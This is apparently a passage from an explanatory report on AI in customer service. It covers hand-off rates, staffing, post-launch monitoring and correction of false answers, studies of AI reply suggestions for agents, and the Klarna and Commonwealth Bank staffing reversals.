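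Companies usually report how many conversations end without a hand-off to a person. The Commonwealth Bank says customers resolved 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations within the messaging channel in May 2026. *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) reports that 80% of customer sessions at Lunar, a Danish online bank, end without a hand-off, and that 70% of those get the top satisfaction rating. Lunar's technology chief says that share is higher than when people answered everything.

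These are the banks' own figures, and they don't show how many answers were correct. A customer who has just been told about a loyalty waiver that doesn't exist would probably give a top rating. Lunar's comparison may also favour the AI, because the hardest fifth of sessions now goes to people, while the earlier ratings covered all sessions. A better comparison would use the same types of question before and after.

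Handing calls to a person also requires enough staff to answer them. If 15% of the telephone company's calls go to a person, the company needs 75 employees at 2,000 calls each. If a faulty update makes the model abstain more often and the share rises to 20%, the company needs 100 employees. Without spare staff, the queue grows and callers hang up at the time when the automated line is least reliable.

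Even 2,000 calls per employee may be optimistic. The British toolkit describes another fictional employee, Marco, whose organisation automates all his easy tasks. He finds the remaining work more interesting at first, then exhausting. In a call centre, the automated line would take questions about opening hours and leave employees with disputes and complaints all day.

When the Commonwealth Bank's system hands a conversation to a specialist, it passes on the context, and an AI assistant provides a summary and suggested replies. The customer does not have to start again, but the specialist receives a second-hand account of the problem, so she should confirm the important details with the customer before acting on them.

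### Monitoring after launch

Once a call ends, nobody is waiting for a reply, so the company can run a slower, more accurate model on every transcript. This model can check the answers against current documents and note where callers repeated themselves or hung up. It can also compare calls to find inconsistent answers. If 97% of household customers who ask about router returns hear "14 days" and 3% hear "30 days", at least one answer must be wrong, and the company can detect this without knowing the correct one. Comparing calls doesn't reveal an error if every customer hears the same wrong answer.

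Staff also need to review a random sample of replies, including ones the automatic reviewer passed, because its report doesn't include the false replies it missed. Suppose it correctly identifies 4,000 false replies in a month and passes a million others, and staff find 3 false replies in a random sample of 1,000 that it passed. That suggests it missed about 3,000, though with such a small sample the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 600 to 8,700. Rare but dangerous topics, such as emergency calls, need separate samples.

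Disparities are harder to monitor because a company seldom records its callers' race or accent. Test calls avoid this problem. Staff play the same questions through the whole system in different voices, as Shamsaie and Modarressi did with speech models, and count the failures for each voice. Test calls can reveal a fault at the hand-off as well as in speech recognition, but they can't show how many customers it affects.

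For real calls, the company could estimate each caller's group from her name, postcode or chosen language. Mistakes in these estimates usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have failure rates of 2% and 4%, and the estimate is right for 80% of the callers in each. The measured rates are then:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2% = 3.6%

The true gap of 2 percentage points appears as 1.2. If the company knows that its estimates of callers' backgrounds are 80% accurate, it can divide the measured gap by 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1) to recover the true one. This assumes that wrongly classified callers fail as often as others in their group, which is doubtful here because a caller whose name and address don't suggest her background may also have a weaker accent.

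Estimating callers' backgrounds creates sensitive information that they never gave. The company could instead ask a random sample of callers about their background and whether they got the help they wanted, although those who gave up in frustration may not reply. It can also check whether failures are concentrated among certain callers, which doesn't require knowing their backgrounds. If the same tenth of callers experiences half of all failures, the company knows that it serves some people badly and can listen to their calls to find out why.

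### Stopping and correcting a false answer

Once the company learns that its line gives the wrong return period, it should stop the line from answering that question, for instance by switching to a script or sending those calls to staff. It can then correct every copy of the rule and test the question in many wordings before turning the model back on.

The company then has to find the people who heard the wrong answer. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend an audit trail that records prompts, outputs and human interventions. Recording the model and document versions too helps staff tell when the error began. A model could search the transcripts by meaning and find customers who heard "a month" instead of "30 days". But if it found 90% of 30,000 affected callers, 3,000 would still believe the wrong rule. Sending the correct terms to everyone who asked about router returns during that period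 is simpler and reaches the missed callers, though some people will get a message they don't need.

Customers who have already acted on the false answer need more than a message. Someone who kept a router past the return limit because the line's answer was 30 days will lose her refund unless the company honours the longer period. The company should decide in advance whether to do so, because staff under pressure may otherwise treat identical cases differently.

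### AI suggestions for human agents

Another option is to have an employee talk to the customer while AI suggests what to say. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large American software company as it gradually introduced a tool of this kind. The tool monitored each text chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

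Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, at 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. When the tool went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so they seem to have learned from it. On topics with too little training data, the tool sometimes abstained from making a suggestion, which is sensible.

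Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the most skilled agents became slightly faster with AI suggestions. Over time, these agents also followed the suggestions more closely, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Being free to ignore bad suggestions is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis of more than 100 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

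The tool used a version of GPT-3, so a current model would probably make better suggestions. The study covers a single company. It measures resolved issues, not false statements, so an agent who passed on an invented refund rule might still have closed the chat as resolved.

A newer experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba also measured whether customers had to contact customer service again. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that agents with AI suggestions worked faster and got higher customer ratings, and that the lowest-rated agents again gained most. But the rate of repeat contacts barely changed, so there is little sign that the suggestions solved more of the customers' problems.

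### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that offers payment in instalments, went further and had AI answer customers directly. In February 2024 its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Fortune (2024). Klarna said conversations had shrunk from 11 minutes to 2 and repeat enquiries had dropped by 25%. The drop in repeat enquiries is encouraging, but customers also stop asking when they give up or believe a false answer.

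In May 2025 Klarna began hiring people so that customers could always reach a human, as PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the AI was getting more work, in reply to the many headlines that treated the hiring as proof that it had failed, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that by November he put the AI's output at the equivalent of 853 agents and its savings at $60 million. If these numbers are right, the AI's workload grew by about a fifth that year.

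In *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, Mitchell (2026) quotes Siemiatkowski as admitting that "we've focused too much on cost". As of February 2026, Klarna planned to use AI for basic service and people for what he called VIP service, which he said everyone who wants a human connection should get. It was recruiting some of its keenest customers to work part-time from home. He also said that none of Klarna's own employees had lost a job to the chatbot, because the company had used fewer outside agents and not replaced staff who left.

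The Commonwealth Bank's reversal was narrower and easier to document. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. But employees told their union that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts*. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

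In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week seems too small to justify the plan. At ten minutes each, those calls would take about 333 hours, or roughly nine full-time jobs. Microsoft says the bank's contact centre handles 50,000 calls a day, so the drop would be less than 1% and hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

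The British toolkit describes a similar failure, in which a fictional manager, Robert, cuts his team because he assumes AI will do much of the work. The remaining staff have to manage the AI as well as their own tasks, and they are afraid to tell him the plan isn't working. At the Commonwealth Bank, employees did speak up, with a union's support. The toolkit recommends testing a tool against people on specific tasks and giving staff a safe way to report problems. The bank could have compared call volumes over several months before deciding how many people it needed.

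The bank has since expanded its use of AI. It had begun building its current system with Microsoft in early 2024, well before the dispute over the voice bot, and in July 2026 it planned to extend the central routing program beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. It has also continued to cut jobs. By September 2026, the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts that year, many of them in technology, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles there.
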